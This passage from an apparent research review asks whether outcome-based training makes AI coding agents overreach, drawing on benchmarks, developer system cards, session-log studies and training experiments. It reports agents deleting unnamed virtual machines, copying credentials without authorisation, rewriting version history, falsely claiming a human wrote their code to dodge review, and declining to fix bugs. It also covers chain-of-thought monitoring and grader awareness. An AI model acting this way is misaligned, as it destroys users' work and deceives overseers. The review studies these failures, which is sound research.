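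*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) comes closer to measuring scope. It classifies 600 rejected agent-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project). Maintainers rejected 24 (4%) as unwanted, either because they did not suit the project's goals or because they contained excessive or unnecessary changes. Excessive or unnecessary changes therefore account for at most 4% of the recorded reasons, though the true share could be higher because maintainers do not always give a reason. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), which includes unreasonable size among its reasons for rejection, reports that maintainers closed without comment most of the pull requests they had marked as low-quality AI work.

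Benchmarks that grade scope separately may give better figures. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes one for which more than 20 open-source developers set the tasks. Its criteria for whether a patch could be merged include scope discipline.

### What differences between models say about training

On SWE-bench Verified, models that solved more tasks showed no clear tendency to leave more unneeded code, though they might be expected to if training on outcomes teaches agents to write it. Across the 18 models, the rank correlation between resolve rate and necessity precision was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both solved about 81% of the tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task and Sonnet left 0.34.

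On DeepSWE the correlation was −0.59, so models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. The correlation was still −0.52 when Goel and colleagues compared each model only with others that had solved the same task, so the pattern is not simply due to stronger models solving harder tasks that need larger patches. The differences were modest, with less than ten points between the best and worst of the 17 models.

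The pattern is clearest among OpenAI's seven models. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 21% of the tasks and had a necessity precision 2.3 points above the average for the same tasks, while GPT-6 Astra solved 67% and was 3.3 points below. Necessity precision does not decline as steadily among Anthropic's six models. Models from one company share much of their data and methods, so the 17 models provide much less evidence than 17 independent training runs would.

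A high resolve rate is also a poor measure of how much outcome-based training a model has had. A model may also be stronger because it is larger or has better pretraining data. On DeepSWE, code that the tests do not require may still be part of a good feature. A stronger model might handle cases that the request implies but the tests do not cover, which would lower its necessity precision. The researchers ran their stricter check only on SWE-bench Verified, so they cannot distinguish this kind of thoroughness from unneeded code on DeepSWE.

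The comparison gives some reason to look for a cause inside the models. Overreach in some trap experiments changed greatly with the harness, but necessity precision on SWE-bench Verified changed by only −1.0 to +1.6 points when three models worked in Claude Code instead of Copilot CLI. The ranking of models was also moderately similar on the two benchmarks, with a correlation of +0.59. A tendency that stays with a model across harnesses and tasks probably comes from how its developer made it, though outcome rewards are only one part of that.

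Even a strong correlation between models would not show what training rewards, which depends on whether attempts with surplus code pass more often than the same model's other attempts at the same task. They might not do so for any model, even if the models with the highest resolve rates wrote the most surplus. Goel and colleagues analysed only successful attempts, and Zhu and colleagues measured excess mainly in repairs that passed, so neither study provides this comparison. (The latter also trained models to make smaller repairs, which tests the effect of a reward directly.)

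Necessity precision cannot fill the gap, because it has no meaning for a patch that already fails its tests. Goel and colleagues also found that 2,607 of 14,591 code blocks lay outside every function the developer had changed. Researchers can count such blocks in failed patches too, to check whether patches that stray from the developer's fix are more likely to pass or fail.

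## What developers and session logs report from real use

The most direct claim that training makes an agent overreach comes from Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3. The launch announcement for the model's July 2026 release lists "excessive proactiveness" as one of its three limitations (Kimi, 2026). Moonshot attributes this to training that particularly emphasized long, challenging tasks, and says the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it runs into a minor problem or an ambiguous request.

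Moonshot knows what went into the model, and companies seldom point out faults at launch, so the statement deserves some weight. But it gives no rate for the behaviour and no comparison with a version trained on shorter or easier tasks. The explanation is also flattering, since it presents the fault as a side effect of a strength. handyai noted in *Model Drop* at the time that K3 launched without a system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), attributes robust performance on long tasks to reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding work, and does not mention proactiveness.

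Even if Moonshot is right, its explanation identifies a kind of task, not a kind of reward. Task length alone could discourage an agent from asking questions. Suppose stopping to ask ends an attempt without credit, and the agent stops at 5% of the points where it is in doubt. It would get through 95% of attempts with one such point, but only 36% of attempts with 20. Training on long tasks would then select much more strongly against asking than training on short ones. But the model may also have imitated examples of agents working alone for hours, which could teach it not to ask even without any reward.

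Moonshot advises writing explicit limits into the system prompt or into AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions kept with a project. This works only if K3 respects written limits, which it mostly did when Lim and Neo tested it.

K3 edited files in reply to questions much more often than two other models did, but this does not clearly confirm Moonshot's account. In the experiment, K3 took over sessions that another model had begun, and Kimi warns that this can make K3's output highly unstable. Some of the difference may therefore come from the handover.

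### OpenAI's replay of its own coding sessions

Measurements in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) show that in agentic coding, the flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol goes beyond the user's intent more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes the problem as a mix of overeagerness to finish and a permissive reading of instructions, in which the model assumes that anything not explicitly and unambiguously prohibited is allowed.

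To estimate the change before release, OpenAI replayed coding sessions from inside the company. It cut each session at a fixed point and had both models continue from there. Another model simulated the results of their tool calls, using the exact state of the code and records of the original session. The simulation was fairly convincing. When a judge had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time.

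A monitor then graded the final turn of each continuation from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, disabling a monitoring system or uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored staff use of the real model. OpenAI published the rates only as a chart and calls them low. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI has not seen Sol take any.

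In one incident, a user authorised Sol to delete three named virtual machines. Sol could not find them where it looked, so it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and may have destroyed unsaved work. In another, when a remote job could not read its cloud files, Sol searched hidden folders for stored credentials, copied them to the remote machine and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running but had not authorised it to move credentials.

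An outcome reward could easily favour the credential copying, because a check on whether the job was running would not detect how Sol gained access. Such a reward seems less likely to favour deleting the wrong machines, because a check on the three named ones would still fail. That incident looks more like a bad guess by an agent that would not stop.

Because both models started from the same points with the same simulated tools, the higher rate must come from Sol itself or from how the monitor reads it. The monitor checks the reasoning a model writes before acting (its chain of thought), so a model that states its plans openly is easier to catch. OpenAI saw this in a separate test of destructive actions, where Sol described planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5, and cautioned that this did not necessarily mean more destruction. Across all its tests of this kind, though, the two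 models were about equally easy to monitor, so the openness of Sol's reasoning is probably not the whole explanation.

OpenAI suspects that part of the cause is Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts, which OpenAI staff use widely. It also saw stronger effects when the system prompt urged the model to keep going. This resembles Moonshot's account, but OpenAI does not identify what in training made Sol more persistent. The link to reasoning effort is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference in overreach between low and high effort.

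### Training against one kind of damage

OpenAI does describe a training remedy for one side action, overwriting a user's own changes and data. It had deployed earlier models with extra cautionary instructions. It trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting even without those instructions, while also trying to make them more autonomous.

Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88. On the stricter measure of completing the task without overwriting anything, both scored 0.44. So the training kept Sol close to GPT-5.5's level, although these figures don't show how well Sol would have done without the training or the instructions. The smaller models, Terra and Luna, did worse at avoiding overwrites, scoring 0.81 and 0.73. That suggests skill is part of the problem, since an agent has to notice a conflicting change to protect it.

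The models were much more reliable where a written policy told them to ask. In tests of computer use, Sol scored 0.98 for confirming financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for other confirmations, all within 0.02 of GPT-5.5's scores. The rise in overreach may therefore be mostly in situations that no rule covers, though these tests did not involve coding.

Some damage after release was simply due to the model's mistakes, though users lose as much as they would from a deliberate deletion. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases when it ran with full access and no sandbox to contain it. While trying to overwrite a variable that holds a directory's location, the model accidentally wiped the whole home directory. OpenAI called this an honest mistake and said it would add safeguards and steer users towards safer permission settings.

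### Anthropic's evidence from inside the model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to further a user's goals. The shortcomings it lists include a case in which Claude, to avoid a second review, tried to claim that a human had written its code.

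Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and concluded that, while taking reckless or destructive actions, the model is aware that they are transgressive. If that is right, an agent can overstep even when it understands the request, so understanding users better would not be enough to prevent it.

The same document reports that the model's awareness of a grader increased during training and was lower in deployment than in training. The increase is consistent with Højmark and colleagues' results on o3. The lower level in deployment suggests that extra steps in ordinary use are more likely to come from habit than from an expectation of being scored.

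Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" for the later models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, up from "very low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It calls Claude's actions in those incidents misaligned but says the models were trying throughout to solve the exercises they had been given.

### What developers objected to in 20,574 sessions

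Companies decide what to disclose about their own models, so records from users are a useful check. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. About six in ten took place in code editors and the rest on the command line.

The researchers used GPT-5.4 to identify episodes in each session in which the agent departed from what the developer had said or meant, and the developer objected. GPT-5.4 then checked its own list and removed claims that the quoted evidence did not support, which reduced the number of episodes from 29,896 to 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

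Self-initiated overreach, in which the agent went beyond the request, appeared in 10.20% of the 16,118 episodes, or about 1,640. The episodes are cases where something went wrong, so the share of all sessions with overreach is smaller. It would be 8% if each overreach episode came from a different session, and lower if some sessions had several.

The category also leaves out overreach that breaks an explicit limit. Tang and colleagues count that as a constraint violation, their largest category at 38.33%. In one such case, a developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent turned it into a full migration workflow. Other constraint violations don't involve scope, so the total amount of overreach can't be calculated from the published categories.

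In the overreach episodes, agents repeatedly treat a narrow task as permission to add infrastructure or change a project's architecture, and they treat a question as permission to edit. One developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent assumed the developer didn't want this and changed the document's format, and the developer replied that the whole presentation should be widescreen landscape. Lim and Neo saw the same thing in their continued sessions, so it was not just a product of their method.

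GPT-5.4 attributed 66.99% of the overreach episodes to "scope overreach", meaning the agent knew what the developer had requested but chose to do more. It also attributed 39.29% to the agent misreading what the developer wanted. An episode can have both labels, as the one about the slides does. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that misunderstanding is only part of the problem.

The cause labels are less reliable than the rest of the analysis, however. GPT-5.4's labels matched the experts' agreed answer 72% of the time, and the two experts initially agreed on only 65% of cases. The label "chose to do more" also nearly restates the behaviour it is meant to explain. GPT-5.4 had instructions to mark a cause as undeterminable rather than speculate about an agent's training, so the two-thirds figure doesn't show whether training was responsible.

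Across episodes of all kinds, 90.50% did little lasting harm, and the developer lost only effort or trust. In 11 episodes, the agent did damage that was hard to reverse. In most of these, it crossed an explicit limit on what it was authorised to do, for example by finalising a release without confirmation, or by rewriting a project's version history and deleting uncommitted work.

### A falling share of complaints

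From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of problems per user message fell, and so did the share of those problems that involved overreach. If more outcome-based training simply led to more overreach, complaints about overreach should have increased as developers extended reinforcement learning to longer coding tasks.

The trend is weak evidence against that idea, because models, harnesses and users all changed over the same months. Command-line sessions also became more common, and they have fewer problems per message (0.051, compared with 0.132 in editors), possibly because the agent does more work between messages. Within command-line sessions, the fall in overreach's share could be due to chance.

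Tang and colleagues suggest that current reward signals may favour correct code and completed tasks over following a developer's constraints and reporting honestly, which are harder to measure. They base this on the growing shares of constraint violations and inaccurate self-reports, but a larger share of a shrinking total doesn't necessarily mean that these problems became more frequent. Overreach also fits the suggestion poorly, because its share fell along with that of coding errors even though tests don't measure it either.

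### Unrequested changes that drew no complaint

The discarded records give some idea of how often overreach passes without comment. Of the 13,778 records that failed the second check, about 2,060 (14.97%) described an unrequested action to which the developer had not visibly objected, more than the 1,640 episodes of overreach in the results. The count is probably incomplete, because GPT-5.4 was instructed to skip self-initiated refactoring and other unrequested work in the first reading.

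Some of the 2,060 may be errors by GPT-5.4. In the others, the developer may have been pleased, may not have noticed, or may have removed the change without comment. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of command-line sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final version. Developers discard code for many reasons, but evidently they often remove it without saying so.

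*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta, counted unrequested changes whether or not the user objected to them. It defined types of misbehaviour from sessions that the company's engineers had marked as disliked, then ran a classifier for each type on 42,807 trajectories sampled from five weeks of ordinary use. The relevant classifier found unrequested changes, including edits to files unrelated to the request, in 2,833 trajectories (6.62%).

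The researchers required each classifier to be right in at least 80% of the cases it flagged. At that minimum, the verified share would be 5.3%, not counting cases the classifier missed. Excessive editing can also count as failing to follow instructions, which the researchers found in 15.95% of trajectories, so the two categories overlap.

Unrequested changes appeared in 6.55% of trajectories with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.2% with the larger Claude Opus 4.5, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. So more capable models do not always overstep more, although engineers may have given the two models different kinds of work.

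Nanda and colleagues also tried to correct agents while they worked. Their system, Wink, monitors a session in the background and inserts a reminder when it detects a problem. A language model classified the agent as having recovered in 87.83% of the 1,627 conversations where Wink intervened once because the agent had drifted from the request. This figure covers both unrequested changes and ignored instructions. An agent counted as recovered if the behaviour stopped and the work moved forward, even if it hadn't undone the unwanted edit. Still, a short reminder seems to change what agents do next, much as a written limit did in the controlled scenarios.

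### Agents that leave problems alone

Some users have the opposite complaint, that agents find a bug and decline to fix it. Knowledge Space's *Agent Scope Evasion*, an anonymous web page, summarises a report about this on the code-hosting site GitHub. The page gives a total of 173 incidents in 17 days. In 73, the agent denied causing the problem, with phrases such as "not caused by my changes", and in 40 it asked whether to continue.

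These numbers are poor evidence of how often this happens. The categories on the page add up to 149, not 173. The data come from a script that searches for set phrases and cannot determine whether the bug fell within the request. But the problem also appears in better sources. Tang and colleagues found agents that kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them not to. In one test, OpenAI counts needless requests for permission as avoiding the task. Anthropic tests for both lazy investigation and overeager behaviour.

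Whether an agent is wrong to leave a bug unfixed depends on the user. An agent that reports a second bug without fixing it is doing roughly what Anthropic's constitution asks for. But Knowledge Space recommends a standing instruction that the agent must fix every bug in the same session it finds it.

Outcome rewards could encourage both overreach and inaction, so complaints about inaction are not evidence against the idea that these rewards encourage overreach. An agent gains by fixing a bug that a hidden test might cover, but not by fixing one that no test covers. It could therefore learn to go beyond the request when this helps it finish, and otherwise to decline extra work as out of scope.

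The page offers a different explanation, that Anthropic went too far in training its models to be less sycophantic, but doesn't test it. It also quotes Anthropic's documentation, which says that Claude Opus 4.6 "would infer what you probably meant" while version 4.7 tends to do exactly what the user asked. If the quotation is accurate, a developer can deliberately change how literally its models take requests from one version to the next. How far a released model oversteps would then depend partly on that choice, regardless of how much outcome rewards contributed.

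### What logs cannot settle

None of these rates describes coding agents in general. Tang and colleagues studied developers who had chosen to make their sessions public, a sample that overrepresents early adopters and leaves out most private and corporate work. Meta's engineers used a custom harness connected to internal tools. OpenAI cautions that its internal results do not directly measure safety outside the company.

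Relying on complaints also distorts the comparison between types of problem. Developers tend to object when an agent ignores a rule or does too much, but they may silently fix a small coding error themselves. Overreach could therefore make up a smaller share of all problems than of the recorded ones, even though developers also let many unrequested actions pass without comment.

The logs are even less informative about training. Tang and colleagues did not compare models because most of the sessions they collected do not record which model was used, and in the rest, Claude models wrote 94.9% of the responses that could be attributed. Meta and OpenAI each compared released models, but these can differ in many ways besides outcome-based training.

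Developers could get much closer to an answer with tools they already have. OpenAI's replay method would work just as well on checkpoints of one model from before and after reinforcement learning. Moonshot could test its explanation by training one copy of a model on long tasks and another on short ones, with the same reward and amount of computation, and counting how often each makes a decision that belonged to the user.

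## Training experiments that penalise unneeded edits

To find out how a reward changes a model's behaviour, a researcher can train two copies of the model on the same tasks and change only the reward. The first copy earns points for passing the tests, and the second also loses points for unneeded edits. Comparing the two copies shows the effect of the penalty. Comparing the first copy with the model before this training shows whether rewarding passed tests makes edits larger.

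Researchers have made both comparisons, mostly with small models that repair one function at a time.

### A reward that subtracts excess edits

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with four billion parameters, to repair short Python programs. They put one to ten small faults into each of 4,141 working programs and kept only versions that failed their tests. For each damaged program, the model wrote 16 repairs, and the training algorithm compared each repair's score with the average for all 16.

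A repair that failed the tests scored −0.2. A repair that passed scored

*reward = 0.1 − excess edit distance*

where the excess is how much more of the code the repair changes than the known minimal fix does. Suppose a group contains just these four repairs:

| Repair | Excess | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, nearly minimal | 0.02 | 0.08 | +0.195 |
| Passes, with some extras | 0.19 | −0.09 | +0.025 |
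| Passes, mostly rewritten | 0.35 | −0.25 | −0.135 |
| Fails | – | −0.20 | −0.085 |

Training here discourages the rewritten repair more strongly than the failed one, even though the rewritten one works. A working repair scores 0.1 minus its excess and a failed one scores −0.2, so a working repair scores lower than a failed one when its excess is above 0.3. GPT-5's passing repairs in the earlier tests had an average excess of 0.438, so a typical one would have scored lower than a failed one.

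Such a harsh rule is workable because the researchers know the minimal fix for every program. The rule penalises only edits beyond that fix, so a fix that has to be long is not penalised for its length. Real bugs can have several good fixes, and there the same rule might teach a model to avoid a sound repair because it is longer than the reference fix.

Zhu and colleagues tested the trained models on 400 programs containing 20 kinds of fault that were absent from training, such as swapping `min` with `max` or `break` with `continue`. The model trained with the full reward passed 78.2% of the programs with an average excess of 0.050. A copy trained on correctness alone passed 73.5% with an excess of 0.189.

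The gap in pass rates is 19 programs out of 400 and could be due to chance. The gap in excess is much more convincing, because two further runs with the penalty, which sampled fewer repairs per program, ended at 0.030 and 0.046. The choice of measure also mattered, since a penalty for cognitive complexity, which reflects branching and nesting, gave an excess of 0.151. The researchers suspect this measure is too coarse for such local repairs.

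### Whether rewarding correctness alone enlarges edits

It is harder to tell whether the correctness reward increased the excess. Zhu and colleagues report the untrained model's results only for a separate test, in which every program has exactly one fault. The untrained model passed 74.5% of those programs, with an excess of 0.089. Comparing that figure with 0.189 suggests that training on correctness doubled the excess.

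But excesses generally seem to be smaller on the one-fault test than on the main one. Reinforcement learning with the full reward gave 0.024 on the one-fault test and 0.050 on the main test, and an imitation-based method gave 0.061 and 0.107. Scaling the untrained model's one-fault result of 0.089 by the same ratios gives between 0.16 and 0.19 for the main test. The ratios are rough because the researchers trained separate models for the two tests.

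Another run supports this estimate. The researchers repeated the full-reward training but trained only a tiny set of added weights, and that model ended with an excess of 0.166. Since training with this reward lowers the excess, the untrained model probably started at or above that level.

Training on correctness probably left the amount of excess editing roughly unchanged. The pass rate also seems to have stayed about the same, so the run taught the model little about repairing code and is a weak test of what successful outcome-based training does. The model is public, so anyone could run it through the main test to get the missing figure.

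Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, compared a reward for correctness only with one that also counted the size of the edit. They used each reward to train two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with three and seven billion parameters, to repair Python programs and circuits described in the hardware language Verilog. The data, settings and number of training steps were the same for both rewards.

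Under the correctness reward, the models passed more often as training went on, and their edits also grew. By the end, the edits exceeded 60% of the original program's length in lines.

The table gives each model's pass rate on one try and, in brackets, the share of its passing repairs that edited no more lines than the reference fix. The shares are calculated from the rates that Ke and colleagues report.

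| Model and language | Before training | Correctness reward | Edit-aware reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Python | 86.3% (70%) | 89.8% (53%) | 91.2% (90%) |
| 7B, Verilog | 57.4% (64%) | 68.4% (12%) | 68.7% (99%) |
| 3B, Python | 53.8% (63%) | 80.5% (43%) | 79.1% (86%) |
| 3B, Verilog | 45.9% (74%) | 47.9% (39%) | 52.6% (71%) |

The share of minimal repairs fell sharply under the correctness reward in all four cases. This is the clearest evidence so far that an outcome reward can cause over-editing. Both rewards were applied to the same starting weights and data, so neither earlier training nor the examples can explain the difference.

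The habit of making unneeded edits also spread beyond the training tasks. When a model trained for correctness on Python was applied to Verilog, the share of its passing repairs that were minimal fell from 64% to 22%, and its pass rate fell by eight percentage points.

An important limit of the experiment is that the model received a description of what the program should do along with the damaged code, so it could write a new solution without finding the fault. In one example, two lines of the function rounded halves the wrong way. The correctness-trained model replaced the whole function, dropping its handling of empty input and adding new errors, while the edit-aware model changed the two lines.

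An agent in a large project cannot rewrite everything from a description, so the growth in edits might be smaller there or take other forms.

The last column helps to explain why the edits grew. The models trained with the edit-aware reward passed about as often as the others, or more often, so rewriting was not necessary for success by the end of training. This fits better with large edits accompanying success than with large edits producing it. Rewriting may still have been the easier way to pass early in training, which could be tested by comparing the pass rates of large and small repairs to the same program at the first training step.

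### How strong the penalty has to be

Ke and colleagues' edit-aware reward gives 0 to a failed repair. A correct one earns

*reward = 1 − β × penalty*

where the penalty lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how large the edit is compared with the other correct repairs of the same program. It applies only when enough of the group passes, 80% in the best version, and β is 0.05. A correct repair therefore never scores below 0.95, and failing can never pay better than a bulky success. The reward also does not require anyone to know the minimal fix.

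A penalty of at most 0.05 still has a strong effect on training when every repair in a group passes, because GRPO's scaling amplifies it. The same happens with a small length penalty on easy tasks.

Stronger penalties lead to fewer correct repairs. On Python with the larger model, raising the penalty strength β from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered the pass rate from 91.2% to 88.8%. A β of 0.2 with a lower threshold of 50% gave 85.1%, almost five points below training on correctness alone. The threshold mattered less than the strength, because removing the threshold at a β of 0.05 lowered the pass rate by only half a point.

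Edit-aware training also made the smaller model's attempts less varied. With ten tries at each Python program, the model solved 81.1% after edit-aware training and 88.4% after training on correctness. First tries were about equally good under both methods, but later tries added little after edit-aware training. A developer who samples many patches and picks the best would therefore get somewhat worse results from the edit-aware model.

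### Imitation, preferences and general ability

Zhu and colleagues compared penalising edits during reinforcement learning with three other ways to reduce unneeded edits, all of which train the model on fixed examples. The first trains it to imitate the known minimal fixes. The second trains it to imitate its own repairs, using only the three smallest that passed out of eight. The third, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains it to prefer the smallest of its own passing repairs to the largest.

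The researchers also tested each model on LiveCodeBench, a set of general programming problems, to see whether the training had damaged other skills. The starting model scored 32.6%.

| Training | Pass rate on new kinds of fault | Excess | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating minimal fixes | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Imitating its own smallest repairs | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
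| Reinforcement learning with the penalty | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

A model trained to imitate minimal fixes had a pass rate of 93.2% on the kinds of fault used in training. But it had learned to undo those particular kinds, and it failed on more than half of the new faults. Among the repairs of new faults that passed, there were very few unneeded edits. The model's general programming score also fell by nearly half.

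Three of the four training methods still worked on new faults, and reinforcement learning gave the smallest edits of those three. It was also the only one of the four that did not reduce general ability. On the one-fault test, which has figures for the untrained model, it cut the excess from 0.089 to 0.024 and left the pass rate about the same. Training only a modest set of added weights gave most of the same improvement. Zhu and colleagues conclude that minimal editing is more a preference than a new skill.

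The preference carried over to real bugs in another language, Java. The bugs came from Defects4J, a collection of faults that programmers had made and fixed. With training, the four-billion-parameter model's excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, and its pass rate fell from 7.4% to 7.0%. For a 14-billion-parameter version, excess fell from 0.105 to 0.074 and the pass rate from 14.9% to 14.5%. The models fixed too few bugs for these results to rule out a modest loss of correct repairs.

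Imitation can do better if the training rewards keeping the original code. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *PAFT*, made preserving individual tokens an explicit part of imitation training. Their method produced more correct repairs than ordinary imitation in all six combinations of model and benchmark they tried, and reduced edit distance by up to 32.6%.

On Defects4J too, one model trained this way made smaller edits without fixing fewer bugs. It fixed 10.1% of the bugs on the first try with an edit distance of 80.7, compared with 8.3% and 148.6 for prompting alone. AdaPatcher, an earlier method that uses preference training to favour small edits, fixed 5.9% with an edit distance of 112.4.

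### Using the developer's patch as a yardstick

Few real bugs come with a known minimal fix, but many come with a developer's patch. *SWE-RL* rewards a model for the similarity between its patch and the developer's, from 0 to 1, and gives −1 if the output has the wrong format. The similarity is twice the amount of matching text divided by the combined length of the two patches. Suppose the developer's patch has 100 characters. A model that reproduces it exactly earns 1. If the model also adds 25 characters, it earns 200/225, or 0.89, and if it adds 100, it earns 200/300, or 0.67.

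Unneeded edits therefore lower the reward, even though it has no explicit penalty for them. But the same formula gives a high score to a patch that matches the developer's except for one wrong character, and a low score to a correct fix written differently. The researchers acknowledge that their reward may discourage equivalent solutions. An all-or-nothing version, which rewarded only exact matches, improved the model's repairs less. Its average reward was still close to zero at the end of training, because real patches vary too much for a model to match them exactly.

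When given the right files, the model trained with the similarity reward completed 34.8% of repair tasks, compared with 29.6% for an imitation-trained version of the same model. The researchers did not measure patch size, so the effect on unneeded edits is unknown.

The researchers traced some over-editing to the way the training tasks were put together rather than to the reward. In early experiments, each task showed the model only the files that the developer had changed, and the model learned to edit every file it saw. To counter this, the researchers added relevant files that the developer had left alone.

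*CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when one model edits code that another wrote. It combines a developer's patch with tests, and its tasks come from real changes to projects written in Rust. The four open models it compared usually made smaller edits to their own code than to other models' code. This held in 14 of 16 pairings, though the difference was statistically significant in only seven.

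Their reward multiplies two terms:

*reward = similarity × execution*

The execution term gives 0.2 if the code builds, up to 0.4 for tests that already passed and up to 0.4 for tests that should now pass. The similarity term is 1/(1 + 0.33 × D), where D is the size of the model's edit divided by the size of the developer's. Size is characters changed times lines changed, with one added to each count, so an edit that changes twice as many characters and lines is about four times as large. A fully correct edit of the developer's size earns 0.75, and one four times as large earns 0.43.

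Zhong and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B, which made the heaviest edits in their comparison, on 355 tasks with a penalty for unneeded edits. Its edits shrank by more than half on most models' code. Across the five groups of test tasks, it passed all the tests on about 380 of 1,881 tasks, up from 304. They did not train a copy on correctness alone, so the extra passes may have come from the additional training rather than the penalty.

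The trained model also returned the code unchanged in 19.94% of cases. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to caution when the model does not know how to make the edit. Their formula can reward this caution. If the unchanged function still builds and passes its existing tests, the execution term is 0.6 and the similarity term is close to 1, so the model earns about 0.6. A fully correct edit more than about twice the size of the developer's earns less. In many of these tasks the unchanged code did not build and would earn nothing, but a model that fails four tasks in five would lose little reward by leaving the code unchanged.

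### From single functions to whole projects

In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) examined patches from 28 repair systems on SWE-bench Verified. The median system's successful patches changed 122% more lines than developers' patches, which is close to the ratio Goel and colleagues found. Explicitly instructing systems to keep changes small seemed to make no difference. Systems with such an instruction changed 209% more lines than developers on average, compared with 191% for systems without one.

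This does not necessarily contradict the results on single functions, where adding one clause to the request reduced the excess in all 50 settings that Zhu and colleagues tried. They changed only the wording, whereas the 28 systems also differ in their models, tools and ways of working. A designer may well add the instruction because a system writes too much, which would hide the instruction's effect. Luo, Keung and colleagues treat their result as an association.

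There are also reasons to expect a real difference between short functions and projects. In a short function, the model has all the code in view and can work out which lines to keep. In a project, much of the surplus is new material, such as tests and scripts that reproduce the bug. One system, Refact, left edits of this kind in 200 of its 372 successful patches. An agent can add such files while keeping every line of the original code. Systems that revised their patches repeatedly also produced patches 406% larger than the developers', compared with 96% larger for the other systems. A request made at the start may therefore have less effect as the work goes on.

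Asking a model to make only the necessary edits is not fully reliable on single functions either. Zhong and colleagues gave Olmo3 7B a detailed list of things to leave alone, and its edits got smaller on some models' code and larger on others'. In Ke and colleagues' Verilog tests, asking GPT-4 for minimal changes raised the share of its passing repairs that were minimal from 3% to 40%, but its pass rate fell from 69.5% to 56.0%.

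On whole projects, it is easier to make a patch smaller than to keep it correct. Luo, Keung and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the finished patches of four systems and asked for more concise versions. SWE-agent's patches went from 691% larger than the developers' to 42% larger. However, the shortened patches solved 29 to 44 fewer of the 500 tasks than the originals, depending on the system.

The same study reports that methods designed for single functions do badly on whole projects. AdaPatcher and Ke and colleagues' PRepair solved between 49 and 102 fewer tasks than the systems they replaced. This may not mean that a penalty on edits destroys correct fixes once the code gets large.

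But the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect. Both methods had to write patches without seeing the original system's. Both also trained small models, while most of the competing systems used much stronger ones. The lost fixes may reflect that these models were worse at programming. Some of their patches were also large. When PRepair worked with SWE-agent's context, its patches were 462% larger than developers' patches. To measure the penalty's effect, someone would have to train the same model on whole projects with and without it, as Ke and colleagues did on functions.

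### Removing unneeded changes from the examples

If a model learned to over-edit by imitation, cleaner examples might teach it not to. Luo, Keung and colleagues used this idea to train RECAP, a separate model built on Qwen3.5-27B that shortens finished patches. Each of its 5,540 training examples pairs a bloated change with a concise one.

Some of the pairs come from an earlier dataset that combined real single-purpose commits (saved sets of changes) into mixed ones, and their target is the bug fix alone. In about two thirds of the examples, the target is a developer's concise patch. A language model made half of the bloated versions of these by inflating the developer's patch with needless helper functions, special cases, comments or renamed variables, and the other half by writing a deliberately extensive patch from scratch. About one in nine of the imitation examples in this set was already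 concise and had an identical target, so that the model being trained would also learn when to leave a patch alone.

Imitation on these examples taught RECAP to cut too much. The four systems had solved an average of 325 tasks. After this first stage of training, an average of 276 of the shortened patches still passed, fewer than the 293 that passed when the same model shortened them without training.

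A second stage of preference training brought the average to 332. The researchers attribute this to the model learning restraint from its own over-aggressive cuts. But they describe the rejected patches in this stage as larger than the developers', so it is unclear why the training had this effect. Showing the model complete, working fixes as the preferred answer may have been enough.

The fully trained version reduced the average surplus from 242% to 4%. The number of solved tasks held steady, but RECAP broke 93 of the 1,300 patches that had worked and repaired 121 that had not. Luo, Keung and colleagues take the repaired patches as a sign that surplus code can cause failures. They may be right, but RECAP also had a second chance to fix each bug, and a capable model would sometimes succeed for that reason alone.

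A developer could apply the same approach to the examples that a coding agent imitates, by taking successful trajectories, removing every change that is not needed to pass the tests, and training on what is left. None of these experiments did this. The developer would also have to remove the steps in which the agent wrote the deleted code. Tests miss a lot, so pruning can remove code that the program needs, as it did when Goel and colleagues pruned patches automatically.

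Selecting training examples is safer than editing them, because the model then trains only on complete repairs that passed. Zhu and colleagues' second method selects the smallest of the model's own repairs. It gave an excess of 0.107, well below the 0.189 from the correctness reward but about twice the excess from the penalty. It also lowered the general programming score by seven points.

### Wanted tests and necessary wide changes

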